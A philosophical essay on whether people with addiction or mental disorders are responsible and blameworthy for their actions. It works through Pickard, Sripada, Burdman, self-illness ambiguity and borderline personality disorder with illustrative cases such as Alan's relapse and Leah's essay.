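Another reply is that the theories are right about Alan's control, and that he seems to have an excuse only because we are reluctant to blame him. Fischer's distinction between being responsible and being blameworthy allows for this, and Pickard has developed the idea most fully. She worked in a therapeutic community for people with personality disorders, many of whom also had addictions. Staff and patients cooked, gardened and made decisions together. If a patient harmed himself or somebody else, the others told him plainly how this had affected them, and he might lose privileges or have to leave the group for a time. But the staff tried to do this with concern and without anger or contempt.

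At first Pickard couldn't see how this attitude was possible. She came to think that responsibility depends on whether the patient has enough choice and control to be answerable for what he does. Blame, as she uses the word, is other people's hostile response to him, which includes feelings such as resentment and scorn and the thoughts and actions that go with them. The staff needed to treat patients as responsible because people don't try to change what they believe they can't change, and to avoid blame because patients who felt rejected were less likely to get better. Pickard adds that responsibility comes in degrees. Someone who drinks to cope with misery and has few other ways to cope may be less responsible than usual but still responsible.

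Singh, in *Blame Without Punishment for Addicts*, objects to Pickard's separation of responsibility from blame. On Singh's view, to be blameworthy is to be responsible for something wrong, so if addicts are responsible for choices that seriously harm other people, they are to blame for them. Singh would separate blame from harsh treatment instead, and thinks that blaming addicts can help them by making clear that they ought to choose differently. The two views are closer in practice than they sound. A therapist who calmly told Alan that he had let his daughter down would be blaming him in Singh's sense but not in Pickard's.

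They still disagree about whether resentment is fitting. Pickard's clinical evidence doesn't settle this, because it shows only that anger does patients no good. A doctor taking a bullet out of a bank robber's leg has good reason not to resent him, but the bank clerk's resentment may still be fitting. Apart from the clinical evidence, Pickard argues that a disproportionate number of addicts have grown up in poverty or suffered abuse, and that a society that tolerates these conditions shares responsibility for the results. This gives many addicts a partial excuse, but not all of them. Flanagan, for example, grew up in a loving home in a prosperous part of New York State, according to Satel.

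Alan's daughter is in a position more like the bank clerk's than the doctor's. Flanagan's *What Is It Like to Be an Addict?* (2025) suggests that different norms may apply to the attitudes of addicts, of the people close to them, and of scientists and institutions. It also argues that giving up shame and resentment altogether would not respect the way most addicts see themselves. If Alan has good control over his drinking for an evening but poor control over a year, his daughter has more reason to resent his coming to her graduation drunk than to resent that he still drinks after fifteen years. He needed to stay sober for only a few hours that day, and he had often done so for lesser reasons.

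## Is a relapse the act of the person who was trying to stop?

Suppose that Alan, who drinks half a bottle of whisky every evening, turns up drunk at his daughter's graduation and is so ashamed that he decides to stop. He pours away the whisky in the house and takes a different route home from work to avoid the pub. He still feels an urge to drink about ten times a day, but each time he rings a friend or goes back to his workshop until it fades. On the twelfth day he feels an urge much like the others, walks to the shop and buys a bottle. By then he has resisted more than a hundred urges and given in to one. It may be true both that he could have resisted this one too, as his daughter says, and that he was bound to slip sooner or later, as Alan says.

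### Fei's mistakes

Sripada's *The Fallibility Paradox* (2019) raises a similar problem about a woman called Fei, who has no disorder. She is deeply committed to doing her best at a fairly demanding psychological task, which she repeats many times in a row. We can imagine that it is the Stroop task, in which she sees a word such as "red" in blue ink and has to name the colour of the ink, holding back her tendency to read the word. If she gets it right 99.5 per cent of the time, she can expect about five mistakes in a thousand trials, and her chance of making none is below 1 per cent.

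Whatever produces Fei's answers is highly responsive to reasons, even on the trials she gets wrong. Fischer and Ravizza's theory therefore seems to imply that she is responsible for every mistake, although nobody could do the task for that long without making any. Suppose that each mistake gives a stranger an electric shock, so that her responsibility is moral. Sripada argues that theories like this imply that too many people are responsible, whereas other critics have used slips to argue the opposite.

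Sripada considers the reply that self-control may produce Fei's correct answers, while a different mechanism, a reading habit that doesn't respond to reasons, produces her errors. But habit and self-control compete on every trial, so it seems arbitrary to say that the mechanism changes whenever habit wins. The dieter could use the same argument to deny responsibility for eating her second slice of cake.

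Defenders of the theory have two better replies. The theory also requires people to know what they are doing, and Fei doesn't realise she is about to say the wrong word. This may well excuse her, but it wouldn't excuse Alan, who knows he is buying whisky. Defenders could also say that Fei was bound to make some mistakes but not any particular one. On the 412th trial, for instance, she was able to answer correctly and nothing stopped her. She might then be responsible for that mistake without being responsible for the fact that she made mistakes at all.

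This is probably the strongest reply, and it applies to Alan too. But it makes Fei responsible five times over for doing as well as anyone could. Fischer's distinction between being responsible and being blameworthy makes this easier to accept, since she was trying as hard as anyone could reasonably ask. Whether Alan was trying that hard depends on what else he could have done to stay sober.

### Two hundred urges

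If Alan has a 0.99 probability of resisting each urge, his chance of resisting two in a row is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent. His chance of resisting 200 in a row is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. At ten urges a day, he would face 200 in less than three weeks. He has an even chance of giving in within the first 69 urges, or about a week. To have an even chance of lasting a year, his chance of giving in to each urge would have to be only about one in 5,300.

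The calculation assumes that every urge is equally easy to resist and that resisting one doesn't change his chance of resisting the next. Neither assumption is likely to be true. The table shows how much the result depends on them.

| What we assume about the urges | Chance of resisting all 200 |
|---|---|
| He has a 1% chance of giving in to each, whatever happened before | 13% |
| He has a 1% chance of giving in on any day, and on such a day he gives in to all ten urges | 82% |
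| The chance of giving in starts at 1% and halves after every fifty urges | 39% |
| The chance of giving in starts at 1% and doubles after every fifty urges | Less than 0.1% |

In the second row he still resists 99 per cent of urges on average, but his failures cluster on bad days, so he is much more likely to get through a given three weeks without drinking. The third row could describe someone who gets better at resisting with practice. If his chance of giving in kept halving for ever, he would have about a 37 per cent chance of never drinking again. The last row could describe someone who is wearing himself out.

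Studies of relapse also suggest that the risk isn't constant. In 1971, William Hunt and colleagues compared relapse after treatment for heroin, smoking and alcohol. In all three cases, roughly two-thirds of people had relapsed within three months, and then the rate slowed. If the risk had stayed constant, only one person in nine would have been abstinent after six months and about one in eighty after a year, but far more were. Either abstaining gets easier, or some people had better chances from the start. The 13 per cent figure is therefore an illustration and not an estimate for any real drinker, but it shows that someone can be very good at resisting each urge and still be likely to relapse.

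### Impaired control without compulsion

Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, uses this idea to answer the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan argues that if we can change what people do just by changing their incentives, they could have acted differently and preferred not to. If someone put a gun to Alan's head in the shop, he would leave without the bottle. On Caplan's view, this shows that when Alan buys it, he is doing what he most wants.

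Sripada thinks this gets the structure of the mind wrong. People constantly have spontaneous thoughts, impulses and cravings, which lead to action unless something blocks them. People can block or weaken them to pursue their goals. In brain-imaging studies, for example, smokers and dieters look at pictures of cigarettes or rich food and are told either to let themselves feel the craving or to reduce it. When they try to reduce it, activity typically rises in regions involved in self-control and falls in regions involved in reward. But people's ability to control their impulses has limits, so they may sincerely aim at one thing and still do another.

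The limits may show up only over weeks or years. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder can resist any single urge to wash their hands, but may have hundreds in a day. Resisting them all is unpleasant and uses up mental capacity needed for planning and solving problems. A person with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder may ignore most distractions without much effort, but still miss enough to lose a job. Sripada calls the first problem cumulative burden and the second fallibility. Sripada mentions only briefly in the chapter that the same type of explanation extends to addiction, but had already written about the cumulative risk of relapse in 2018.

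If this is right, we learn very little from the gun case, because the gun gives Alan one overwhelming reason at one moment. His difficulty is resisting ten times a day for months, usually for reasons no more vivid than they were the day before. Sripada adds that many people with mental disorders go to a clinic week after week for demanding treatment, which is hard to explain if they are already doing what they most want.

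This account is also better than just saying that addicts' desires are hard to resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* points out that marking badly written essays and changing a dirty nappy are hard, yet nobody thinks this excuses people who don't do them. Abstaining is a different kind of demand because it requires doing something hard a thousand times without a single failure.

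A relapse usually takes much longer than a slip in the Stroop task. Alan has to put on his coat, walk to the shop, pay and open the bottle. If he had an independent nine-in-ten chance of stopping at each of three steps, he would reach the end once in a thousand times. So something must make him more likely to fail to stop at one step if he failed at the step before.

Levy argues plausibly in *How Addicts Lose Control* that addicts' behaviour in getting and using drugs looks controlled because it is a sensible way of pursuing what they want at the time. They lose control over the states of mind that guide this behaviour, which can shift when something reminds them of the drug. Alan might see an advertisement for whisky and come to think that he deserves a drink after eleven good days. Every step to the shop would then make sense to him. Unlike Fei, who failed to act on a judgement, Alan would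 have failed to hold on to his. Sripada also proposes that many addicts have distorted impressions, such as that they can't cope without the drug, and don't reliably notice and correct them.

### How strong are the cravings?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people typically rate their desires for drugs as moderate in strength and almost never choose the highest rating. In a 2012 study it cites, Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues gave beepers to 205 adults in Germany for a week and collected 7,827 reports of desires of all kinds. Most of the participants weren't addicts, so the study is weak evidence of how strong an addict's cravings are. But they acted on about 17 per cent of the desires they tried to resist. If ordinary people fail this often with everyday temptations, it may be generous to suppose that Alan fails only once in a hundred times.

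Other researchers give the strength of the urge a larger role. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* argues that addictive urges come mainly from intense "wanting", which drugs produce by making parts of the brain more sensitive, though impaired self-control can also play an important part. This wanting is a motivational pull that can persist after someone has stopped enjoying the drug, and moderate ratings of how strong a desire feels may not measure it well. The two views are partly compatible, because an urge can be both frequent and strong without being irresistible.

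Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes a more direct test of control in a little over 120 people, some of them addicted to cocaine. They learned to respond to certain images to win points, and the researchers then told them that some of the responses had lost their value. The cocaine users were worse at holding back the worthless responses. They also did worse on a control task that tested whether they could follow such instructions at all, but the difference in holding back responses remained significant (p = 0.004) after the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers concluded that habit had more influence on the cocaine users than on the others.

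The cocaine users did worse on a task that had nothing to do with cocaine, which is some evidence against Dill and Holton's (2014) claim in *The Addict in Us All* that addiction does not result from generally impaired self-control. They argue that if it did, addicts would be selfish and short-sighted about everything, and they aren't. The weakness was modest, though, and may not matter much outside the laboratory. It may also have come before the addiction.

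### Part of him loves whisky

According to Sripada's own theory of the deep self, Alan's relapse expressed something about him even if his control failed, unless he was acting from a true compulsion. On this theory, even a flawed care is enough to make an action one's own.

McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, objects that this makes people responsible for relapses they were struggling to avoid. Many addicts who want to recover still care about being high and feel loss at the thought of giving it up. One told researchers that they loved using and would still be using if they could do it "successfully". Another counted two years on heroin among the best of their life. Their relapses therefore express a flawed care, so Sripada's theory classes them as weakness of will. McConnell finds this counterintuitive because these people's lives look so miserable.

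Misery is evidence that the relapse goes against most of what the person cares about, though it is not an excuse in itself, since people can freely make themselves miserable. The theory seems to give this evidence too little weight. McConnell suggests three ways Sripada could respond.

The first is to say that a care for drugs is partly inauthentic. McConnell cites Dill and Holton's work on abnormal surges of dopamine, which can make people want and value a drug out of proportion to what it gives them. But a willing addict's care for the drug has the same origin. If the surges excuse Alan, they should also excuse the willing addict, who Sripada's theory was supposed to imply is responsible.

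Another option is to say that responsibility comes in degrees, and that people are less responsible when they act on a care that conflicts with most of their others. This ranks Alan and the willing addict correctly. However, the dieter's fondness for cake also conflicts with most of what she cares about, so she would count as less responsible too. So would a generally kind man who is cruel to his wife once a month, which seems wrong.

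The last option relies on what McConnell calls care-shift. Some people care about being high at one time and completely repudiate it at another, and they might be less responsible for acting on unstable cares than on stable ones. This fits people who feel disgusted by the drug as soon as the craving passes. It fits Alan less well, because his love of whisky has returned every evening for fifteen years and his resolution is only twelve days old.

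Gorman, in *What is the Difference Between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, also asks whether people would see some point in acting on their desire, but doesn't count making the desire go away as a point. On this view, Alan was weak-willed if he drank because he loves whisky, but compelled if he drank only to get rid of the craving. Someone who drinks to escape withdrawal is harder to classify, because relief from suffering is a good aim. Krieger (2024), in *Torturous Withdrawal*, argues that the emotional pain of withdrawal compels much addictive behaviour. If so, people can act under compulsion even when they see a point in what they are doing.

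It seems best for Sripada to accept that Alan's relapse expresses something about him, but deny that this settles how much we may blame him. In Watson's terms, the relapse is attributable to Alan because he really loves whisky, but whether he is accountable for it depends on his control. In *Craving and Control*, Tadros (2023) contrasts two explanations of why some addicts may not be responsible. One, which Tadros attributes to the legal philosopher Michael Moore, is that they cannot control what they do. The other is that they act on desires poorly integrated with their other motives. The first bears on accountability and the second on attributability, so we may not have to choose between them.

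### More and less control

Burdman (2021), in *A Pluralistic Account of Degrees of Control in Addiction*, argues that this control comes in degrees. A person has more control if they would respond to more good reasons to act differently in similar circumstances. Burdman compares two men who get drunk on the same night: Mark, who drinks occasionally, and John, who is severely alcoholic. Both would put down their glasses if one more beer would kill them on the spot, so neither has lost control completely. But Mark would also stop for many lesser reasons that would not stop John.

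Burdman argues that even if death were the only thing that would stop John, he would still differ from someone acting under pure compulsion, though it would be natural to say that he had no real control. We may need to draw a line between having control and lacking it for moral or legal purposes, but Burdman thinks we can put it where those purposes require. Burdman also doubts that typical addicts have so little control.

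Addicts can differ in the kind of control they have. Some see clearly that they should stop and don't, while others are in denial about the harm and so fail to recognise the reasons to stop. Burdman compares the process that leads to a decision to a ping-pong ball rolling across a surface while air currents push it in different directions. Addiction tilts the surface slightly towards the drug, so the ball is more likely to roll that way, but a strong enough current can still push it elsewhere. The causes of the tilt may include strong or frequent cravings, a tendency to notice anything connected with the drug, unstable judgements, and a habit of giving too little weight to the future.

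Alan's control also depends on his circumstances. He has more of it in his workshop than he would at a wake where his old friends kept filling his glass. Going somewhere he used to drink could bring on cravings, and having nowhere else to go could leave him with fewer ways to avoid them. On Sripada's theory, these differences affect his responsibility only if they change which cares his drinking expresses. On Burdman's, they can directly reduce his responsibility, even if he loves whisky just as much in every place.

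Burdman tests the view on the case of Max, who runs a small hotel. One night a guest is rushed to hospital, leaving Max as the only adult who can look after her young child, and he gets very high. We would blame him less if we learned that he had a severe opioid addiction that began with proper medical treatment. But we would still blame him somewhat, whereas we wouldn't blame him at all if he had had an epileptic seizure instead. This seems right, and it is hard to explain on a theory that doesn't allow degrees of responsibility. On Sripada's theory, Max would be fully responsible if he cared about being high, and completely excused if he didn't.

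But the graded view doesn't fully capture Alan's problem either. If he really had a 99 per cent chance of resisting the urge on the twelfth day, he had a great deal of control, and the view seems to imply that he was highly responsible for giving in. He differs from an occasional drinker in how often he needs that control. A goalkeeper who saves 99 shots in 100 will still let in more goals than a much worse one who rarely faces a shot. Burdman allows that frequent cravings can reduce control by making resistance harder, and that recovering addicts may stay sober only with tremendous effort. But even if the effort never weakened Alan's control, he would still be likely to give in eventually because he faces repeated urges.

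It would therefore be unfair for his daughter to demand that he never slip, even though he could have resisted on the day he slipped. But she can fairly demand that he do what he can to make slips rarer, for example by avoiding wakes with his old friends, asking his doctor about medicine for the cravings, and ringing someone when an urge comes. He had rung his friend on most other days. She can blame him if he walked to the shop with the phone in his pocket and didn't try to ring anyone.

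## Where does the person end and the disorder begin?

Alan knows he loves whisky, even while he is trying to give it up. People with other disorders are often much less sure which of their thoughts and wishes are really theirs. Elyn Saks, an American law professor who has schizophrenia, wrote in a memoir that she was Elyn with her family and friends, Professor Saks at work, and "the Lady of the Charts" when she was ill. *Selves hijacked* (Bortolan, 2022) quotes her account of days when she believed that only the Lady of the Charts was real, that she had faked her way into her job, and that she belonged in a mental hospital. On other days she thought she had no illness, and that the Lady would disappear if she could only get off her medication.

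Philosophers and psychiatrists call this difficulty in telling oneself apart from one's disorder "self-illness ambiguity". Dings and de Bruin (2022), in *What's special about 'not feeling like oneself'?*, argue that it is an extreme form of a common uncertainty about what caused our behaviour. People who have snapped at a partner, for example, often wonder whether the cause was hunger, stress at work or their upbringing. Hunger is an easy case because we know where it comes from and how to get rid of it, whereas a mental disorder can affect someone's moods, beliefs, relationships and work all at once.

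### Me or my illness?

In 1992, the sociologist David Karp described self-help groups for people with depression and bipolar disorder. One member was trying to discover "my basic personality aside from the disease". Another couldn't decide whether to go back to teaching preschool, and wondered whether she really didn't want to or whether her illness was the reason. Golova and Dings (2025), in *Explicating the complexity of self-illness ambiguity*, point out that these are different questions, although philosophers tend to treat them as one. The first member was asking how a person is related to an illness, while the second was asking whether she or her illness produced a particular reluctance.

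Someone can ask the teacher's question without asking the personality seeker's. A man with diabetes may wonder whether low blood sugar made him shout at his son without ever wondering whether diabetes is part of who he is. But the answer to one question can influence the answer to the other. A third member of Karp's groups had kept enrolling in college courses and dropping out. She used to think she did this because she was easily bored, but later decided that her illness was to blame. Without that explanation, she might have seen herself as the sort of person who gives up.

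The teacher's question matters more for responsibility, because we usually praise and blame people for particular things they do. The woman who dropped out had stopped blaming herself, and her professors might have wondered whether to be annoyed with her. Another member, whose husband had bipolar disorder, said it was sometimes unclear whether he or the illness was talking. Ruth has the same problem with Tom if he was manic when he told her that nobody at the table had ever really liked her.

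"Was it Tom or the mania?" combines two questions. One is about attributability, whether the remark expressed what Tom really thinks of Ruth. The other is about accountability, whether he could have held it back. If he has long despised her and the mania only removed his restraint, the contempt was his own, but he may still have an excuse for voicing it. We can't assume that the more the illness contributed, the less Tom did, because the illness isn't a separate agent.

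### Finding the boundary or drawing it

Realists think there is a boundary between self and illness for people to discover. Ballesteros, Fernández-Castro and Núñez de Prado-Gordillo (2025), in *It Doesn't Feel Like Myself*, find this assumption in the psychiatrist Peter Kramer's description of Margaret, a patient with depression. Kramer wrote that her guilt "was not Margaret", because a disease had replaced her own feelings with others. When she recovered, Margaret kept repeating, "I'm back." Realism explains this well, and also explains how people can be wrong about which feelings are their own. It can also be a relief, and many women with postnatal depression have felt less guilty once they thought of it as a medical condition.

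One difficulty for realism is that symptoms shade into ordinary moods. Realists can reply that the boundary is real but blurred, though Ballesteros and colleagues think this leaves too little for anyone to discover. Their conclusion seems hasty, since we can tell when we are at the top of a hill even though the hill has no sharp edge.

Sofia Jeppsson argued in 2022 that even a clear boundary might not help the person looking for it. If a woman suspects that her last thought was a symptom, that suspicion might be a symptom too, and so on indefinitely. Jeppsson proposes that patients decide where to draw the line, with help from clinicians, friends and family, and that we judge the result by ethical standards, such as whether it helps them recover. This view is constructivist because it holds that no boundary exists until someone draws one. On this view, the teacher could stop searching her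 mind for the true source of her reluctance and ask what sort of working life she wants.

According to *Re-Solving the Self-Illness Ambiguity*, the philosopher Şerife Tekin objects that Jeppsson overestimates how well patients can construct a story about themselves, ignores how many conflicting stories they may have, and says too little about how to proceed. A disorder can also distort deliberation, just as it distorts introspection. A severely depressed woman might decide, after much thought, that her feeling of worthlessness is the truest thing about her. Jeppsson replies that a decision doesn't have to rest on a fact beyond all doubt, and that people can revise it if it serves them badly. This may stop the endless doubting, but it won't help someone who is too depressed to see that her decision is serving her badly.

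Other people may see it for her, though they can also do harm. Pete Shaughnessy, who founded the campaign group Mad Pride, recalled that after six weeks of freedom he was taken to hospital against his will and told that everything he had felt and loved in that time was "all a delusion". Ballesteros and colleagues hold that social norms limit the stories people can keep up about themselves, but that people can contest those norms. In a gentler example of theirs, someone with depression regards a wish to be alone as a symptom, and a parent might reply that this person spent long hours playing alone as a child and seemed to enjoy it. This reply is persuasive because it appeals to a fact. There may be no single line between self and illness, but a sensible constructivist has to respect the many facts about what somebody was like before they became ill.

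### Can Tom disown what he said?

Suppose that Tom, now well again, agrees with his therapist to think of the remark as the mania's and not his. This may help him stop brooding and get on with his life, but it doesn't follow that he is excused for making the remark.

His decision can't change whether he was able to stop himself at the dinner. If it could, he would become innocent on the day he made it and guilty again if he changed his mind. Two men who behaved identically might also deserve different treatment because their therapists gave them different advice. Golova and Dings distinguish the most helpful way for a patient to think about an illness from the most accurate one. The therapist is right to care about what helps Tom, but Ruth has reason to want the accurate account.

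Tom can't decide by himself what the remark expressed. If he said the same thing about Ruth to his sister last year, when he was perfectly well, he can't truthfully say that the thought came from the mania. He also has to be consistent. If he wrote his best song in the same week and wants credit for it, he needs a reason for thinking that the song was his and the insult wasn't. He may have one if he had been working on the song for months and had never had an unkind thought about Ruth before, but preferring the song is not enough. Jeppsson's ethical standards might limit him too, since a story that is good for Tom may be unfair to Ruth.

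A decision can do more about the future. Tom can disown contempt that he really did feel by refusing to act on it any more. He can apologise, take his medication, and ask Ruth to ring his brother if she ever again hears him talking very fast. If he keeps this up, the contempt may fade, and his later actions will express something else. Deciding may also be the only option left when the facts don't settle the question. If nothing in the teacher's past shows whether her reluctance is really hers, she may make it hers by choosing another career and sticking to it.

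### Degrees of involvement

*Re-Solving the Self-Illness Ambiguity* proposes replacing the boundary between person and disorder with degrees of involvement in an action, an idea from the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby. Patients would consider one action at a time and ask how far their values guided it, how well they could weigh reasons and act on them, and how far they recognise the motive as their own. This avoids part of Tekin's criticism because patients don't have to produce a coherent story of their whole life. The table applies the three questions to some examples.

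| Action | Did the person's values guide it? | Could they respond to reasons? | Do they recognise the motive as their own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom insults Ruth out of spite | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom insults Ruth when manic, having despised her for years | Yes | Hardly | Not afterwards |
| A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder washes his hands for the tenth time | No | Partly, since he can put it off | No |
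| Nadia panics and fails to defend Owen | No | Not during the panic | Yes, she says she was afraid |

These answers are more informative than a verdict of "self" or "illness", but they can't be combined into a single degree of blame, because they mix evidence about accountability with evidence about attributability. We should also be careful with people's accounts of their own motives, since anyone who regrets an action has an incentive to disown whatever led to it.

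### A disorder made of traits

Tom's mania ended, and Margaret could say that she was back, but someone with a personality disorder may have no earlier, healthier self to return to. In *Nurture before Responsibility*, Kong summarises the American diagnostic manual's definition of such a disorder as enduring patterns in how someone thinks, feels, relates to others and controls impulses. The patterns are inflexible, depart from what the person's culture expects, and cause distress or impairment.

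If a man has been grandiose since his teens, his grandiosity is as much a part of him as another man's shyness. Some addicts come to see themselves as addicts, but a personality disorder is by definition a matter of lasting traits. These may include what the person values and cares about, so deep-self theorists should often regard the resulting actions as the person's own. If the grandiose man insults someone, it makes little sense to attribute the insult to his disorder rather than to him. If he has an excuse, it must concern what he was able to recognise and control.

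Borderline personality disorder is a difficult case because one of its main features is an unstable sense of self. It affects between 0.7 and 2.7 per cent of people (Faggioli, Esposito and Stanghellini, 2024, *Identity and Temporal Fragmentation in Borderline Personality Disorder*). People with the disorder often fear abandonment, have intense, rapidly changing emotions, and injure themselves. Kong cites estimates that about 70 per cent attempt suicide at least once and about 10 per cent die by suicide. Their goals and values may also change so often that it is hard to say what their deep selves contain.

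### Leah's essay

Gold and Kyratsous (2017), in *Self and identity in borderline personality disorder*, try to explain why an unstable sense of self goes together with impulsiveness and broken commitments. They borrow a model from decision theory that treats a person as a series of short-lived agents, each with its own preferences. All these agents may want a report finished, but each may prefer that another write it.

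Suppose that Leah, a trainee nurse with borderline personality disorder, has an essay due on Saturday that will take her five evenings, from Monday to Friday. Suppose also that she loses 2 points of enjoyment each evening she works, and that the essay will be worth 30 points to her on Saturday if she finishes it and nothing if she doesn't. If she considers on Monday only what would be best for her that evening, she will go out.

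She could avoid this in two ways. One is to feel connected to her future self and care what happens to that self. If she gives Saturday's 30 points only a quarter of their weight, they are still worth 7.5 to her on Monday, which is enough to get her started. But on a bad evening Saturday may feel so remote that she gives it no weight.

The other way is to identify with her future self, which means recognising that Monday's Leah and Saturday's Leah are the same person. She then asks what she wants from the whole week and what she has to do tonight to get it. The essay gains her 30 points and the work takes away a total of 10, so she sits down to write. Gold and Kyratsous call this intrapersonal team reasoning, because the Leahs of different evenings act like members of a team. It doesn't require her to feel close to Saturday's Leah or to see her life as a story.

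Gold and Kyratsous suggest that people with borderline personality disorder may find it hard to identify with their past and future selves. If so, they would tend to act on passing preferences and abandon long-term plans. This would connect two parts of the diagnosis, the unstable sense of self and what the manual calls disinhibition, which includes acting on impulse, taking dangerous risks and failing to honour promises.

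In the model, instability could also sustain itself. Suppose that Leah is willing to write on Monday but knows that on each of the next four evenings there is only an even chance that she will still be willing. Her chance of finishing is then one in 16, so Monday's work brings her less on average than the 2 points she loses by doing it, and she might as well go out. If the chance each evening were nine in ten, her chance of finishing would be about 66 per cent and it would make sense to start. Like Alan with his morning resolutions, she may deliberate well on Monday and still be unable to make a decision that will hold on Thursday.

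The evidence for this account is indirect, because none of the findings directly measures whether people identify with their future selves. People with the disorder often have gaps in their memories of their own lives, and remembering the past uses some of the same brain circuits as imagining the future. If they also find it hard to imagine themselves next week, that might explain why consequences a week away don't motivate them. They also tend to put off decisions until circumstances force one on them. Gold and Kyratsous call the link with imagining oneself at other times speculative, and say that the memory findings also fit the theory that patients lack a coherent story about themselves. Intense emotions might also cause both the changing goals and the impulsive behaviour.

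If the account is right, Leah may have a partial excuse for dropping the essay, or for breaking her promise to help her friend Priya move house. The account is less useful for explaining anger, which *Borderline Personality Disorder and Moral Responsibility* concentrates on because it is probably what people most often blame these patients for. Suppose Priya cancels a dinner, and Leah, convinced that her friend is abandoning her, sends forty furious messages in an hour. Her excuse, if she has one, would be that she misread the cancellation and so failed to see a reason to stop, or that she was too distressed to act on the reasons she did see. It would have little to do with how her values had changed since Monday.

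### Are some personality disorders moral conditions?

The diagnostic manual has grouped borderline personality disorder with the antisocial, narcissistic and histrionic personality disorders, under the name "Cluster B". The philosopher Louis Charland argued in *Moral nature of the DSM-IV cluster B personality disorders* (2006) and elsewhere that these are moral conditions and not medical ones. One of his arguments is about how psychiatrists identify them. The manual's criteria include lying, lack of remorse, exploiting other people and inappropriate anger, and it is hard to describe these without making a moral judgement. His other argument is about treatment:

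1. Treatment for these disorders succeeds only if the patient's moral character improves.
2. If a condition can be treated only by improving someone's moral character, it is a moral condition.
3. So these disorders are moral conditions.

In the chapter *Character*, Charland connects this with the "moral treatment" of the eighteenth century, when doctors such as Philippe Pinel and lay reformers such as William Tuke competed over who should be in charge of treating the mad.

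A critic might say that recovering from a knee operation takes patience and determination too, and nobody thinks a bad knee is a moral condition. Charland could answer that patience is only a means of mending the knee, whereas for a narcissist, treating other people better is itself a large part of recovery. That answer is fair for narcissism but less convincing for borderline personality disorder, since feeling empty, losing touch with one's surroundings and injuring oneself are not moral faults.

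Peter Zachar and Nancy Nyquist Potter replied to Charland in 2010 that a condition can be both moral and medical. They accepted that diagnosing borderline or narcissistic personality disorder involves negative moral judgements, but argued that both may also have essential non-moral features, and so can be genuine psychiatric disorders. This seems right, and it also means we can't use the classification to decide whom to blame, just as we can't settle that by calling addiction a brain disease.

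### Learning to wait

*Is Borderline Personality Disorder a Moral or Clinical Condition?* points out that Charland based his argument from treatment mainly on dialectical behaviour therapy. The psychologist Marsha Linehan developed this therapy for people who repeatedly injured themselves or attempted suicide. For about a year, patients have weekly individual sessions, attend a class to practise skills, and can phone their therapist for help using them.

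Leah might learn to check her fears against the facts, and notice that Priya cancelled the dinner because her son was ill. She might also learn to splash her face with cold water and wait twenty minutes before sending anything. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, checking the facts improves her receptivity and waiting improves her reactivity. She has to want to change, and Priya will probably find her a better friend, but she can learn both skills without her values improving. This counts against Charland's claim that treatment must improve a patient's moral character.

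Trials suggest that dialectical behaviour therapy works, though perhaps no better than other good treatments. In 2006, Linehan and colleagues reported a trial of 101 women who had recently attempted suicide or injured themselves. Some had a year of dialectical behaviour therapy and the others a year with therapists known locally as experts in difficult cases. Over that year and the next, 23 per cent of the women who had dialectical behaviour therapy attempted suicide, compared with about 46 per cent of the others. In 2009, Shelley McMain and colleagues compared dialectical behaviour therapy with carefully organised general psychiatric care in 180 patients. After a year, both groups injured themselves much less often, and they did not differ significantly on any outcome. A Cochrane review in 2020 combined seven trials with 376 participants and found that dialectical behaviour therapy reduced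 self-harm by 0.28 standard deviations more than usual treatment did, a fairly small effect in which the reviewers had low confidence.

Linehan and colleagues tested the importance of the skills more directly in 2015. They gave each of 99 women either the full therapy, a version without individual sessions, or a version without skills training. Self-injury fell more in the two groups that learned the skills, which supports the idea that practising them gives people more control over whether they injure themselves. But suicide attempts fell by similar amounts in all three groups, which suggests that something else, perhaps regular attention from someone who knew the women well, helped to prevent them.

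Patients' control may also depend on how other people respond to them. Kong imagines a student, Anne, who cuts her arms when her psychiatrist seems cold or ends a session early. On Pickard's approach, staff might calmly hold her responsible and impose consequences, such as withholding comfort after she has cut herself. Kong worries that Anne would take this as rejection, which is what makes her want to cut herself. Kong argues that patients like Anne need other people to accept their feelings and needs before anyone treats them as responsible, and finds this idea in dialectical behaviour therapy. McGeer and Pettit hold that people become more responsive to reasons when others hold them to account, but doing this too early or too coldly could make Anne less responsive. That is a good reason for staff to be careful, though it doesn't show that she was unable to stop cutting herself.

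Priya is Leah's friend, not her therapist, so she needn't hide that the forty messages hurt her. She can fairly expect more of Leah now that Leah has practised waiting for a year, even if Leah is just as afraid of losing her. She would also have more reason to complain if Leah had turned down a place in treatment than if Leah had spent the year on a waiting list.

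## Must a life hang together over time for its actions to be one's own?

Leah's borderline personality disorder makes her goals change from one evening to the next, so she finds it hard to keep to a plan, such as finishing an essay that takes five evenings. Some philosophers think that how a life hangs together matters to responsibility more generally, and they often explain this in terms of stories. An action may get part of its meaning from the story of a life, or understanding stories may help people respond better to reasons.

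### A sentence in the book of a life

By the late 1990s, the debate about Jones₄, whom Black was ready to control but never did, had come close to a stalemate. Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, tried to get past it by asking why we value acting responsibly. He suggests that people who think responsibility requires alternatives assume we value making a difference, by choosing which of several open paths the world will take, whereas he thinks we value expressing ourselves.

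Keith Wyma, who thinks that responsibility requires alternatives, remembers first riding a bicycle without training wheels at age four. His father ran beside him, ready to tighten his grip if Wyma swerved. Wyma couldn't have fallen, but he thinks the triumph was his because he could have wobbled enough to need steadying. Fischer replies that it was his because of how he pedalled and balanced, and that the chance to wobble added nothing.

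Fischer compares responsible action to the work of a sculptor. If the sculptor hadn't made his sculpture, a friend would have made one exactly like it. The sculptor makes no difference to what kind of sculpture the world contains, but his work still has value because he expresses himself in it. Someone could object that the friend's sculpture would have been a different object, so the sculptor did make a difference. Fischer finds this a less natural explanation of why we value the sculptor's work.

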